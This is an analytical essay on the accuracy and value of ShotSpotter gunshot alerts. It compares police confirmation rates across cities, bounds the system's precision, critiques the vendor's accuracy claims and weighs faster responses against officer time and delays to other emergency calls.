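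Cook's team counted every report of gunfire in the trial area, whether it came from ShotSpotter, from a 911 caller or from both. There were 1,447 reports, and police confirmed 282. It would be easy to divide one by the other and announce a confirmation rate of 19% for ShotSpotter, but more than a quarter of those reports had nothing to do with ShotSpotter. The Minneapolis Office of the City Auditor gives the percentages for each source, which allow a fairer calculation. (The counts below are approximate because the percentages are rounded.)

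| Who reported the gunfire | Reports | Confirmed | Confirmation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShotSpotter only | 825 | 73 | 9% |
| ShotSpotter and 911 | 217 | 96 | 44% |
| 911 only | 405 | 113 | 28% |
| All ShotSpotter alerts | 1,042 | 169 | 16% |

Police confirmed 9% of ShotSpotter alerts when the system was the only source, and 44% when a resident had also called 911. Calls accompanied 57% of confirmed alerts and 14% of unconfirmed ones, a ratio of about four to one. A call is therefore real evidence, but weaker than in the invented example of the neighbour's call, where the ratio was ten to one.

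In Durham, police confirmed 911-only reports about three times as often as ShotSpotter-only alerts. ShotSpotter may have been wrong more often than the callers. The 911 reports may also have been easier to confirm, because a caller can tell officers which yard to search, and a burst of shots that neighbors hear leaves more casings than a single round that only the microphones pick up. The data can't be used to separate these explanations.

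The table also shows how much the definition of "confirmed" matters. Durham police confirmed fewer than half of the alerts that came with a 911 call, so a call can't have been enough by itself. Under New York's rule, at least on paper, a call is enough. If Durham had used that rule, all 217 of those alerts would count as confirmed, and its confirmation rate would rise from 16% to 28%.

Unlike the New York and Chicago figures, the Durham study offers a rough check on missed shootings that is independent of the network. In the trial area, someone was wounded or killed in 52 incidents. ShotSpotter sent alerts for 26 of them, and people called 911 about 50. Many of the misses were presumably indoor shootings, but the researchers attributed eight to human or system error. If the other 18 were all shootings that ShotSpotter isn't designed to detect, it caught 26 of the remaining 34, or 76%. That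 is below the 90% ShotSpotter promises in other cities, though with only 34 incidents, the true rate could plausibly be close to 90%.

Durham's council voted in March 2024 not to extend the contract.

### Arrests and casings are different measures

Other cities' figures look much worse, mainly because they count something narrower. The MacArthur Justice Center cites a city analysis from Atlanta which found that 3% of alerts in early 2019 led police to shell casings. That figure leaves out gunfire confirmed only by a bullet hole or a witness. The center also cites an investigative report which found that 5% of alerts in Dayton, Ohio, between December 2020 and June 2021 led police to report a crime of any kind.

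Reports on Houston usually count arrests. Police there linked 54 of 2,330 alerts (2.3%) to an arrest between December 2020 and September 2021. The MacArthur Justice Center gives the figure as "less than 2%", perhaps because it leaves out arrests with only an indirect link. Smart Cities Dive, citing Houston media, reports that 5% of alerts led to an arrest between December 2020 and September 2022. This figure may be higher because slow investigations had more time to end in an arrest, or because the reporters defined a link more loosely.

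An arrest rate is a poor measure of how often alerts were right, because most people who fire a gun outdoors are gone when police arrive. In New York, police confirmed nearly 17% of alerts over nine years but made an arrest after only 0.7%. Houston's 5% is an arrest rate, not a confirmation rate, and is higher than New York's.

Brooklyn Defender Services compared how often police in eight cities, including Houston, Dayton and Durham, found evidence of gunfire after an alert. It argued that police can't be to blame, since the rates are low everywhere. The comparison is some evidence against blaming a single lazy department. But it can't rule out that gunfire usually leaves little for any department to find, in which case the rates would be low everywhere even if the alerts were accurate.

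Boston's results differ somewhat from this pattern. Brooklyn Defender Services cites an analysis of police records by the American Civil Liberties Union's Massachusetts branch, which campaigns against police surveillance. Nearly 70% of Boston's alerts led to dead ends, leaving about 30% that did not. Police also traced 16% of alerts to ordinary city sounds such as fireworks, backfiring cars and construction, three times New York's share in June 2023. Boston's officers may have searched harder, or they may have been more willing to write down an explanation. Either would leave fewer alerts unconfirmed and raise the shares attributed to gunfire and to other sounds, even if the microphones were identical.

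### Audits in 2025 and 2026

Recent audits have paid more attention to what the alerts achieve. The Pittsburgh City Controller (2025) used data from the police bureau's crime analysts to review the city's ShotSpotter contract and the system's use and effectiveness. Burdelski (2025) reports that the audit found faster police response but little effect on arrests. The controller is a city official with no product to sell, and SoundThinking, the company that makes ShotSpotter, was satisfied enough with the report to host a copy on its website.

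Duke's Wilson Center later studied Fayetteville, another North Carolina city, but couldn't calculate a confirmation rate because the data didn't record whether police had verified gunfire at the scene. The researchers could still compare types of alert, as reported in *Wilson Center Releases Independent Evaluation of Fayetteville’s ShotSpotter Installation*. Police found less evidence and fewer victims after alerts for only a few rounds and after alerts labeled "probable gunfire", which ShotSpotter's reviewers use when they're unsure. This would be expected if doubtful alerts are more often false. But a single shot also leaves less evidence than a dozen, so the finding about small numbers of rounds is harder to interpret.

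The newest audit is from Minneapolis, the only place in Minnesota that uses ShotSpotter. Stern (2026), in *Overview*, reported that some council members wanted financial accountability, while police advocates praised the technology. The city's audit committee took up the auditor's report on 24 August. According to Govly (2026), which tracks government purchasing, the auditor raised concerns about effectiveness and oversight, and the contract is due for reconsideration in March 2027.

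Audited cities are not a random sample. For its 2024 overview, the Minneapolis Office of the City Auditor chose cities where the debate had attracted publicity, and it acknowledged that this left out cities that had adopted the technology quietly. If networks that disappoint people attract more scrutiny, the published confirmation rates will be lower than the average for all cities, by an unknown amount.

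### The figures side by side

In the table below, both New York counts come from one police spreadsheet, and all the Chicago counts come from one dispatch database. Agreement between counts from the same city therefore shows that the sums were done correctly, but not that officers recorded the outcomes well.

| Who counted | Place and period | Divided by | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
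| New York City Comptroller, city auditor | New York, eight months in 2022–23 | 8,317 alerts | Police confirmation; a 911 call is enough | 12.7% |
| Brooklyn Defender Services, public defenders | New York, March 2015 to August 2024 | 75,266 alerts | Police confirmation; a 911 call is enough | 16.6% |
| Chicago Office of Inspector General, city watchdog | Chicago, January 2020 to May 2021 | 50,176 alerts | Probable gun crime | 9.1% |
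| Chicago Office of Inspector General, city watchdog | Chicago, January 2020 to May 2021 | 41,830 alerts with an outcome | Probable gun crime | 10.9% |
| Goudie and colleagues, television reporters | Chicago, January 2020 to spring 2021 | 37,763 alerts | Violent or gun-related crime | 11.0% |
| MacArthur Justice Center, lawyers in a court case | Chicago, July 2019 to April 2021 | ShotSpotter dispatches | Gun-related crime | 11% |
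| MacArthur Justice Center, lawyers in a court case | Chicago, April 2021 to April 2022 | About 35,000 dispatches | Gun-related crime | 9.6% |
| Duke University, for a city trial | Durham, one year from late 2022 | About 1,042 alerts | Police confirmation; a 911 call isn't enough | 16% |
| American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts, campaigners | Boston | ShotSpotter alerts | Anything but a dead end | About 30% |
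| City of Atlanta, the customer | Atlanta, January to July 2019 | ShotSpotter alerts | Shell casings | 3% |
| Investigative reporters | Dayton, December 2020 to June 2021 | ShotSpotter alerts | Any reported crime | 5% |
| Houston police, the customer | Houston, December 2020 to September 2021 | 2,330 alerts | Arrest | 2.3% |
| Houston media | Houston, December 2020 to September 2022 | ShotSpotter alerts | Arrest | 5% |

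## How many of the unconfirmed alerts were false?

New York police officers answered 940 ShotSpotter alerts in June 2023 and found no evidence either way after 771 of them. Most of the argument over ShotSpotter's accuracy is about alerts like these. Brad Lander, then the comptroller, treated them as false alarms, while the company, SoundThinking, treats them as gunfire. In a July letter to Lander, SoundThinking (2024) argued that officers often find nothing after a real shooting because shooters flee with their guns and sometimes pick up the casings. The police department agreed, and added that evidence can turn up later.

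### Between 13% and 95%

Assume that police were right about the alerts they did settle, so the 122 confirmed ones were real and the 47 unfounded ones were false. If q is the share of the other 771 that were real, then:

precision = (122 + 771q) / 940

Precision was between 13% (122 / 940), if all 771 unconfirmed alerts were false, and 95% (893 / 940), if all of them were real. If fewer than 45% of the 771 were real, most of the month's alerts were false.

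To narrow this range, somebody would have to know how often New York's police find evidence after real gunfire. Call that the find rate. As long as the confirmations are correct:

confirmation rate = precision × find rate

The audit supplies the left-hand side, 13%, but neither of the numbers on the right, and any of these combinations would produce it:

| Share of the 771 that were real | Precision | Find rate |
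|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13% | 100% |
| 25% | 33% | 39% |
| 50% | 54% | 24% |
| 75% | 74% | 17% |
| 100% | 95% | 14% |

The top and bottom rows are both hard to believe. The top row is right only if officers found evidence every time somebody fired a gun, even if it was one revolver shot into the air at 3 a.m. For the bottom row to be right, officers must have identified every harmless noise that set off a ShotSpotter alert, although a backfiring car would usually be gone by the time they arrived.

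Auditing more months in the same way wouldn't separate precision from the find rate. The nine years of New York data that the public defenders analysed give a more exact confirmation rate, but they have the same problem.

### What an empty street proves

SoundThinking's letter gives good reasons why the find rate might be low. Revolvers don't eject casings, and casings from a gun fired from a car may stay inside it. Witnesses may refuse to talk. The police department also pointed out that most alerts come in the evening or early morning, when officers have little or no access to private cameras. So the 87% of alerts that police didn't confirm can't be taken as a count of false alarms.

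But the letter also says that the absence of evidence of a shooting "isn't evidence of absence", which is too strong. If false alarms never produce evidence, finding nothing multiplies the odds of gunfire by one minus the find rate, which is the share of real shootings where officers find evidence. Finding nothing therefore lowers the odds by only 14% if the find rate is 14%, but halves them if it is 50%.

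The letter's accusation that the comptroller used "its own metric" for a confirmed shooting is weaker, because the auditors took the classifications from the police department's spreadsheet.

The police told the auditors that an overwhelming majority of alerts lead to a complaint report and then a follow-up by precinct detectives. If so, the department's case files would show how many of the 771 alerts it confirmed through evidence found later. The department keeps no count, so the claim remains untested, though a clerk could test it by reviewing a few hundred of those files.

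SoundThinking also argues that a missing 911 call is weak evidence of a false alert, because 75–80% of shootings in New York go unreported. This may well be true, but such figures can be circular. SoundThinking's *Misinformation in the NYC Comptroller's Report* cites a Brookings Institution study, Carr and Doleac (2016), for a figure of over 80%, and that study relied on ShotSpotter data for its count of gunfire. The company reasoned the same way about Cleveland, where about 10% of alerts had a matching 911 call. It concluded that roughly 90% of gunfire would have gone unreported without ShotSpotter, which follows only if every alert was real. Assuming all the calls were about real gunfire, the unreported share would be 80% if half the alerts were real, and 23% if only 13% were.

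The letter's most direct evidence is five recordings from February, April and May 2023. Police confirmed none of these alerts, and SoundThinking says even an untrained listener can tell that the sounds are gunshots. If that's right, some unconfirmed alerts were real, which hardly anybody should doubt. But the company picked these five from about 2,900 alerts that police didn't confirm in those months. A random sample of 200 would have been much more persuasive, particularly if listeners had also heard recordings of fireworks without knowing which were which.

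### Where the 97% comes from

SoundThinking advertises that ShotSpotter is 97% accurate, with a false positive rate of 0.5%. The company commissioned reviews of these claims from Edgeworth, the consultancy that also wrote its rebuttal in Chicago. Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022) covers 2019 to 2021, and Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023) adds 2022.

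The accuracy figure depends on customers reporting errors. If a police department thinks ShotSpotter made an error, it can tell the company, which opens a ticket, reviews the incident and decides whether it was a false alarm, a miss, a shot mislocated by more than 25 metres, or no error. Edgeworth took the company's alert counts and ticket rulings, checked them against samples of the monthly scorecards that customers receive, and recalculated the percentages. Its 2022 figures were 97.63% for accuracy and 0.36% for customer-reported false alarms.

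Edgeworth did the calculations but didn't listen to a sample of recordings or visit any scenes. In the 95% figure above, an alert counts as correct unless a customer complains and SoundThinking agrees. An officer who finds an empty street has no error to report, so all of New York's 771 unconfirmed alerts would normally count as correct.

The 0.36% false alarm rate seems to omit even false alarms that police know about. ShotSpotter sent 270,367 alerts in 2022, so that rate would mean about 970 false alarms across all customers. New York's police traced 47 alerts to something harmless in June 2023. At that pace, New York would have 564 a year, more than half of the 970, despite receiving only 4% or 5% of all alerts. Probably many departments don't report false alarms, or SoundThinking doesn't accept all of their reports. Unusually many fireworks in New York are a less likely explanation, because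 Boston's police traced an even larger share of their alerts to ordinary sounds.

Edgeworth considered that some customers rarely report errors. When it removed the tenth of customers who reported least, accuracy for 2021 fell only from 97.79% to 97.26%. It also tried assuming that these customers reported as often as the customer at the 10th percentile, and that every extra report was a genuine error. Accuracy again fell by less than one percentage point. These tests show that the average isn't high just because a few departments rarely report errors. But they don't help if nearly all departments underreport, because even the customer at the 10th percentile reports very little. A comparison with the customers who report most would have been more useful, but Edgeworth doesn't give one.

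Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) object in *The need for rigorous software verification and validation of ShotSpotter* that customer error reports are no replacement for testing, and that SoundThinking hasn't published error rates measured under realistic conditions. Max (2023) makes a similar case in *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method*. He heads the forensic science division of the Cook County public defender's office, whose clients benefit if courts distrust the alerts. He also cites the 89% of investigations in which officers found no evidence as a sign that the technology is unreliable, but that figure has the same problem as New York's 87%.

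### New York's 90%

SoundThinking's letter also calls the score in its New York contract an "accuracy rate", even though false alerts raise it. In Manhattan in January 2022, 100 more false alerts would have raised the score from 102 / 122 (84%) to 202 / 222 (91%), above the 90% target.

The letter's monthly scores also don't rise and fall with the rate of confirmed gunfire. Of the eight months that the New York City Comptroller examined, July 2022 had the highest confirmation rate, and ShotSpotter scored between 81% and 91% in the five boroughs that month. March 2023 had the lowest rate, and the scores were between 94% and 98%.

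The formula also counts an alert in ShotSpotter's favour without any confirmation, but counts a missed shooting against it only if police confirm it. The June 2023 figures allow a rough version that requires police confirmation for both alerts and misses. The borough scores that month ranged from 90% to 97%, so with 940 alerts there were between about 29 and 104 known misses. Police confirmed 122 alerts, so ShotSpotter caught between 54% and 81% of the shootings that police could confirm.

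This calculation is a fairer comparison than the one in the contract, but it doesn't give the system's true sensitivity either, because it leaves out unreported misses and any real gunfire among the unconfirmed alerts.

### Firing guns on purpose

Live-fire tests get around the problem of missing evidence because police fire guns at known places and times, and researchers check what the network reports. In an early test in Redwood City, California, ShotSpotter detected about 80% of the shots. Ratcliffe, Lattanzio and colleagues (2018), in *A partially randomized field experiment on the effect of an acoustic gunshot*, note that the system did better with several shots than with one, and that its performance also depended on the type of weapon.

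*Precision and accuracy of acoustic gunshot location in an urban environment* (2021) uses data from live-fire tests in Pittsburgh. When six or more sensors contributed, the calculated location was within 15 metres of the gun for 96% of shots. That's good evidence that ShotSpotter can locate a gunshot that enough sensors pick up.

Every sound in the test was a gunshot, so the result isn't evidence about false alarms. A detector that called every loud noise gunfire would pass. Adding firecrackers, nail guns and backfiring engines would let testers measure a false positive rate for each kind of sound, but not precision.

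### The Philadelphia experiment

Ratcliffe and colleagues tested a different system, SENTRI, on real streets. Each SENTRI sensor sits beside a police camera and turns the camera towards a suspected shot, and an analyst then watches the video. The researchers paired camera sites with similar gun crime, income and land use, and planned to choose at random which site in each pair got a sensor.

Only eight of the 17 final pairs followed the plan. In five others, the city had to swap the two sites because of technical problems. In two pairs, the city installed sensors at both sites by mistake, so the researchers had to find new comparison sites for those four sites. They counted gunshot incidents from all sources within 900 feet of each site for about eight months before and after installation.

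The sensors increased the number of gunshot reports police had to answer by an estimated 259%. Incidents that officers confirmed with casings, a victim, a witness or bullet marks rose by only 18%, which wasn't statistically significant.

Both estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for confirmed incidents runs from a 39% fall to a 129% rise, so the sensors could have doubled their number. The interval for all incidents runs from a 79% rise to a 620% rise, so the two intervals overlap.

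The comparison sites are an advantage over the city audits because they make it unlikely that a general rise in gunfire caused the extra reports. But confirmation still depended on officers finding evidence, so the extra incidents could have been false alarms or real shots that left little evidence. Ratcliffe and colleagues warn against assuming that no gun was fired. They also quote a 2016 article that put false alarms at 80–90% of the sounds registered in the first couple of months, including one from a bird that hit a power line. That suggests many of the extra incidents were false. We can't infer much from this about ShotSpotter, which compares several sensors and has its own staff review the sound.

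### Alerts with and without a 911 call

A Duke University study of Fayetteville lets us raise the lower bound. *Evaluation of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation* (Gettleman and Kendall, 2025) examined 975 alerts from the first 18 months. Because police confirmations were missing, it counted an alert as confirmed if officers recorded any evidence, victim, witness, arrest or report. 67% of the 204 alerts with a 911 call met this loose standard, as did 24% of the 771 without one.

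Shell casings are a cleaner measure. Officers found them after 52.5% of alerts with a call and 16.5% of alerts without one. Now make two assumptions:

- Every alert with a call was real.
- Real gunfire that nobody calls about leaves casings no more often than gunfire that somebody does call about.

Then at least 16.5 / 52.5, or 31%, of the alerts without a call (about 242) must have been real for officers to have found so many casings. Adding the 204 alerts with a call gives 446 of 975, so precision was at least 46%.

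The same calculation with Durham's confirmation rates gives a minimum of 37%, more than twice the 16% that police confirmed there.

The first assumption is weaker, because neighbours, like sensors, can mistake firecrackers for gunshots. If a fifth of the alerts with calls were false, the minimums would fall by a fifth, to 37% in Fayetteville and 29% in Durham. Officers might also pick up casings from an earlier shooting on the same block. Even so, it is very unlikely that all the unconfirmed alerts in these two cities were false.

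The true figures for real gunfire may be a good deal higher. Casings were about a third as common when there was no 911 call, but property damage was only a sixteenth as common (1.4% against 22.1%). If the only difference were more false alarms, both would be rarer in the same proportion. People presumably call 911 when a bullet hits their car, and gunfire that hits nothing leaves less for officers to find. The shortage of casings could therefore partly reflect a different kind of gunfire rather than more false alarms.

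New York's figures don't allow this calculation. A 911 call is enough to confirm an alert there, so the calls can't serve as a separate check.

Gettleman and Kendall also compared ShotSpotter alerts with ordinary emergency calls. Police filed an incident report about as often after an alert with no call (17.8%) as after a call about gunfire with no alert (18.0%). The researchers could match 5.8% of calls to a recorded crime against a person, compared with 1.5% of alerts. That gap may only mean that people are quicker to call when somebody is under attack.

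Other recent evaluations have been more favorable to ShotSpotter. *FY21*, an evaluation for St. Louis by Mares, Murphy and Maier, concludes that it produces few false positives. They argue that firecrackers and backfires don't carry as far as gunshots, so requiring several sensors to pick up a sound filters most of them out. This is sensible, though the surge in New York's alerts around 4 July seems to count against it. Two of the three authors work for the St. Louis police. *FY21* also describes 68,000 alerts as about 55,000 "shooting incidents", of which about 51,000 had no matching victim. Counting all of those as shootings assumes that the alerts were right.

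In Cleveland, university researchers found the technology "largely accurate", according to Signal Cleveland, although the vast majority of alerts didn't lead officers to collect evidence. Both can be true if officers rarely find evidence of real gunfire, which might be the case there. The police force shrank from 1,550 officers at the end of 2019 to 1,151, and tired officers with other calls waiting may not spend long looking for casings. Losing staff can therefore lower a city's confirmation rate even if the technology is just as accurate.

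### A study that would settle it

To find out how many alerts are false, researchers would need evidence that doesn't depend on what the shooter left behind, and video is the best candidate. They could choose blocks where cameras cover nearly the whole street, draw 400 alerts from those blocks at random, and have people watch the footage and mark each alert as gunfire, something else or impossible to tell. The viewers shouldn't know what the police found or how sure ShotSpotter's reviewer was.

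A sample of 400 alerts would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. If the viewers couldn't decide on a fifth of the alerts, the possible values for precision would span 20 points, before adding the margin of error. In New York's audit, they span 82 points.

Blocks with many cameras aren't typical, and shooters may avoid them. So the researchers should also choose unconfirmed alerts at random from the rest of the city and send a second team to search those sites in daylight. If the second team often finds fresh casings or bullet holes that patrol officers missed, the officers' find rate must be low, and more of the unconfirmed alerts were probably real. To estimate how many gunshots the system missed, the viewers would also need footage from times when the software or a reviewer dismissed a loud sound.

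Who runs the study matters. Matthews and colleagues cite IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking software, which calls for testers of critical systems to be independent of the developer in their methods, management and budget. The researchers would also exclude police departments, which have a stake in whether the software is accepted. A city auditor or a university could meet those conditions if it drew the sample itself. New York's police can already view footage from cameras near an alert, so much of the cost would be paying people to watch it.

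## What do the alerts gain, and what do the false ones cost?

How many false alarms a city should tolerate depends on what it gains from real alerts and loses on false ones. The clearest gains are that police arrive a minute or two sooner and learn of some shootings that nobody reported. Evidence that fewer people get shot is much weaker. But alerts also take up officers' time, and in Chicago they seem to have slowed the response to other emergencies. A false alarm can also bring armed officers to somebody who has done nothing dangerous.

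### A minute or two sooner

In New York, the comptroller's auditors found that police reached ShotSpotter alerts 1 minute 38 seconds faster than emergency calls about shots outdoors. Fayetteville's records show where a gain like this comes from. Gettleman and Kendall timed each stage of the response in the three areas with microphones, starting when police received the report:

| How police heard | Until dispatch | Until first officer arrives | Time at the scene |
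|---|---|---|---|
| 911 call only | 204 seconds | 541 seconds | About 10 minutes |
| Alert only | 69 seconds | 422 seconds | About 11 minutes |
| Alert and 911 call | 68 seconds | 375 seconds | About 19 minutes |

When an alert comes without a call, officers are dispatched 135 seconds sooner but arrive only 119 seconds sooner, so the whole gain comes before anyone starts driving. Fayetteville's rules probably explain much of this gain. Officers must watch the ShotSpotter app throughout their shift, and any officer who isn't on a more urgent job must go straight to the alert's location. The police manual has no specific procedure for a resident's call about gunfire. A city could therefore get some of this gain without microphones by treating residents' calls the same way.

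Durham's trial gives a rough idea of how much ShotSpotter speeds up police response. On the day it went live, police also raised the priority of all gunfire reports across the city. In *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation*, Cook and Soliman (2024) compared response times to 911 calls about gunfire in 2022 and 2023. The median fell by 56 seconds outside the trial area, where police had the new priority but no microphones, and by 130 seconds inside it. They estimate that ShotSpotter accounted for the 74-second difference.

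The slowest responses improved more. At the 90th percentile, the gain over the rest of the city was 218 seconds. (The evaluation's conclusion gives 114, which doesn't match its own calculation.) Both estimates are probably too low for calls that came with an alert, because two-thirds of the calls in the comparison had none. They also leave out any time residents take to call.

Piza, Mohler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence*, used satellite tracking of patrol cars in Kansas City and Chicago. They timed each car only from when it came within 500 metres of the reported location until it arrived. For reports of shots fired, Kansas City officers took 267 seconds after an alert and 391 after a call. The times in Chicago were nearly the same, at 139 seconds after an alert and 149 after a call. Officers in both cities also parked closer to the reported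 location after an alert, which makes sense because someone indoors who hears a shot may have only a vague idea of where it came from. The results were less consistent when somebody had been shot. When the victim survived, Kansas City officers took 45 seconds longer after alerts than after calls.

SoundThinking's *Evaluation of Duke Law Study on Fayetteville’s ShotSpotter Installation* presents the Fayetteville results as confirmation that the technology delivers faster, more precise responses. The company is right about speed, but Gettleman and Kendall couldn't tell whether the faster responses had helped investigations or victims, and speed is useful only if it improves outcomes like these.

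### Shootings that nobody reported

New York's police confirmed 122 alerts in June 2023, and 33 of them (27%) had no matching 911 call. Police might never have heard about those shootings without the alerts. In Durham the share was 43% (73 of 169), partly because police there, unlike New York's, didn't accept a 911 call alone as confirmation.

Police in Durham collected evidence after 71 of the 73 shootings and made arrests after seven. In six of those seven cases, the arrests were directly tied to the shooting. Police also seized five guns, and ballistic records linked some of them to earlier shootings. In May 2023, officers responded to an alert about gunfire that nobody had called in, and stopped a private car that was taking a wounded man to hospital. He survived, and casings from the scene helped police arrest a suspect the following week.

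But police answered 825 alerts that came without a call that year, which is about 118 for each arrest and more than 400 for each of the two wounded people. Whether this was a good use of officers' time depends largely on what else they would have been doing.

More evidence hasn't clearly led to more solved cases. Piza and colleagues found that Kansas City police collected 30% more ballistic evidence in the area with microphones than in similar areas without them. In Chicago, police were 45% more likely to recover a gun after a fatal shooting in a covered area than after one elsewhere. Neither city solved a larger share of its shootings.

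Cook and Soliman also found no sign that faster responses to 911 calls in Durham produced more arrests, evidence or witnesses. For shootings with a victim, the share that led to an arrest fell from 27% to 19% in the trial area, and from 30% to 28% elsewhere. With only 52 such shootings in the trial area that year, chance could easily explain the larger fall. The lack of improvement isn't very surprising, because someone who fires from a car can be several streets away in a minute, and police won't catch them by arriving after five and a half minutes instead of nearly seven.

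### Do fewer people get shot?

If police learn about more gunfire and collect more evidence, they might catch more shooters and discourage others. Chicago is the largest test, since its network grew from about 3 square miles in 2012 to more than 130 by 2018. *Staggered deployment of gunshot detection technology in Chicago, IL* (Connealy, Piza and colleagues, 2024) compared police districts that got the network with a weighted mix of areas that had similar trends beforehand. It found that police recovered more guns, but it found no effect on fatal shootings, non-fatal shootings, other serious gun crimes or calls about shots fired.

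In their longer study, Piza and colleagues compared individual street segments in Chicago instead of districts, and found about 16 more fatal shootings and 78 more non-fatal ones than expected in the covered areas. It's hard to see how microphones would cause more shootings. More likely, violence was rising in those places for other reasons and the comparison streets didn't reflect that rise. An imperfect match could just as easily produce an apparent fall, so results that favour the technology also call for caution.

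In Kansas City, calls about shots fired were 22% lower than in comparison areas, but shootings didn't change detectably. There may have been less gunfire that hit nobody, or residents may have stopped calling because they assumed the microphones would alert the police. Some of that may have happened in Durham too, where 911 calls about gunfire fell by 12% in the trial area and 2% in the rest of the city. A fall in calls is therefore poor evidence of a fall in gunfire. Piza says in Northeastern University's *ShotSpotter improves detection and response to gunfire, but doesn’t reduce crime* that faster arrival didn't improve public safety in either city.

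Connealy and colleagues do, however, cite two evaluations that found reductions in gun violence. One, by Mares, who also worked on the St. Louis study, found a 46% reduction in gun assaults in Cincinnati. The other found a 24% reduction in violent gun crime in Winston-Salem, North Carolina. If the technology generally had effects that large, they should have been visible in Chicago and Kansas City. Perhaps the reductions depended on how local police used the alerts, or perhaps the comparison areas were a poor match.

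Cook and Soliman point out that a 10% reduction in Durham's gun violence would be valuable but would be lost in the normal variation from one quarter to the next. With about 50 shootings a year that wound or kill somebody, it would mean five fewer. The Durham trial can therefore show that ShotSpotter didn't reduce violence dramatically, but not that it failed to reduce it at all.

A simple before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of Chicago switching its network off in 2024, because it would also count changes that would have happened anyway. In Durham, response times fell by 130 seconds where ShotSpotter was installed, but they also fell by 56 seconds in areas without microphones, so the same comparison would have overstated the system's effect. It would also have been misleading in Fayetteville, where gun crime was already falling before the network went live.

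Such a study can still reveal a large, sudden change, which would be worth investigating. It is most useful if it counts people with gunshot wounds, because someone usually reports those whether or not the city has microphones. Recorded gunfire is a bad measure because police stop hearing about shots that nobody reports once a city turns off its network, so the count would fall even if people fired just as often.

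### What a minute is worth to someone who is bleeding

The strongest argument for accepting many false alarms is that an early alert might save a life. Durham has one plausible case. In July 2023, officers reached a shooting in under four minutes, found a victim with life-threatening injuries and stopped the bleeding. A resident also called 911, but 47 seconds after the first alert. Cook and Soliman think those 47 seconds may have saved the victim's life, though nobody can confirm it.

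One such case counts for a lot in a cost-benefit analysis. American agencies put a dollar value on preventing a death, and Cook and Soliman quote the Environmental Protection Agency's figure of $11.4 million. Durham's trial cost about $225,000, including the connection to the dispatch system, so saving one life would cover about 50 years of the service, before counting officers' time. Chicago's network cost an estimated $8.9 million a year, so it would have had to save one person roughly every 15 months to break even.

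This makes the calculation very sensitive to a number that nobody knows. The largest direct comparison comes from Camden, New Jersey, where Goldenberg and colleagues (2019) examined 627 shootings. According to Piza and colleagues' summary, police and ambulances arrived faster when there was an alert, and police drove the victim to hospital in 36% of those cases, compared with 4% of cases that began with a 911 call. Yet the death rates did not differ significantly. Alerts may still save some lives, because the two groups may have had different injuries and a modest difference in deaths is hard to detect. But if a faster response saved a large share of victims, the study would probably have detected it.

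Alerts also rarely lead responders to a wounded person whom nobody else has reported. In Fayetteville, first responders gave aid after 9.3% of alerts with a 911 call (about 19 cases) and 0.4% of those without one (about three). Every homicide with an alert also had a 911 call. In Durham, residents called 911 about nearly every shooting with a victim. Alerts could therefore save lives mostly by helping responders reach people sooner after shootings that police would have heard about anyway.

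### Officer hours and slower answers to other calls

New York's auditors counted 426.9 officer hours spent on alerts in one month, or about 14 hours a day. At roughly a thousand alerts a month, that is a little under half an hour each, so the auditors probably counted one officer per alert. If two went, the true total was twice as high, which is still a small amount of time for the country's largest police force.

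The burden was heavier in Chicago. *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* (Topper and Ferrazares, *Journal of Human Resources*, July 2026) measured the response to 911 calls unrelated to gunfire. After a police district began using ShotSpotter, dispatchers took 22% longer to send an officer, officers reached the scene 13% later, and the chance of an arrest fell by 9%.

Topper and Ferrazares (2024) give more detail in an earlier draft with the same title, which covers urgent 911 calls from 2016 to 2022. Chicago brought ShotSpotter to 12 of its 22 police districts between January 2017 and May 2018. The economists compared how each district's response times changed after it got ShotSpotter with how they changed over the same period in districts without it. The delays were about one minute at dispatch and two minutes by arrival. Only about 3% of urgent calls led to an arrest, so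 a 9% reduction means roughly three fewer arrests per thousand calls.

They attribute the delays to officers being busy with alerts. Chicago sent officers to about 70 alerts a day, and each took around 20 minutes at the scene. More than three officers went to each alert on average, which added up to about 75 officer hours a day, compared with 23 if only one officer had gone each time. Dispatch was 27% slower on days when a district had fewer officers than usual and 14% slower on other days. On the day shift, when alerts were least common, officers' arrival times hardly changed.

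Each additional alert in a district was also associated with a six-second increase in that day's average dispatch time. A covered district had about six alerts a day, which would account for 36 seconds of the roughly one-minute delay. That is close enough to make the explanation credible but doesn't prove it, because a day with a lot of gunfire is likely to be busy for other reasons too.

One weakness is that about 45% of arrival times are missing, apparently because officers often don't report when they reach a scene, although the dispatch times are complete. Another is that Chicago opened new police support centres and introduced body cameras around the same time, but adjusting for these changes made little difference.

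A more serious doubt is that the comparison districts that never got ShotSpotter were generally less violent, so their response times might have changed differently anyway. One remedy is to compare places that all got the network, but at different times. *The Trade-Offs of Gunshot Detection Technology* (Kinsman and colleagues, 2026) does this in Detroit, comparing areas that got ShotSpotter in March 2021 with areas that got it later. When Topper and Ferrazares restricted their Chicago data in this way, they still estimated a delay but could no longer rule out chance. They plausibly attribute this to losing about half their data.

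Cook and Soliman wrote that they did not endorse the findings of a 2023 version of the Chicago study, but gave no reason. They expected any delay to other calls in Durham to be small, because the alerts without a 911 call added only about 2% to the city's calls of the same priority. In Chicago, six alerts a day in a district with around 73 urgent calls added about 8%. The two cities' experiences are therefore compatible. A department with officers to spare can handle alerts that would make other callers wait longer in a department short of officers.

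Some of the people who wait may be badly hurt. Topper and Ferrazares estimate that police arrived 69 seconds later on calls for emergency medical services. Chicago's ambulance crews are supposed to hold back until police arrive if a scene might be dangerous, so a police delay can delay treatment. The draft cites Wilde (2013), who found that one more minute of emergency response time raised deaths by 8–17%. We can't apply that figure to every medical call in Chicago, because ambulance crews often don't need to wait for police. But if we count the time saved for shooting victims as a benefit, we also have to count the time lost by stabbing victims as a harm, and apply the $11.4 million to both.

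In the 2023 draft of *The Effect of ShotSpotter Technology on Police Response Times*, Topper and Ferrazares found tentative signs that fewer gun-related 911 calls ended with an injured victim with ShotSpotter in use. The 2024 draft, however, found no lasting change in the total number of gun victims in the covered districts.

False alarms don't cause all of these problems. Officers searching an empty street are just as unavailable when the sound was a real shot as when it was a firecracker. Removing every false alarm would free only some of their time, and we can't say how much because the share of alerts that are false is unknown.

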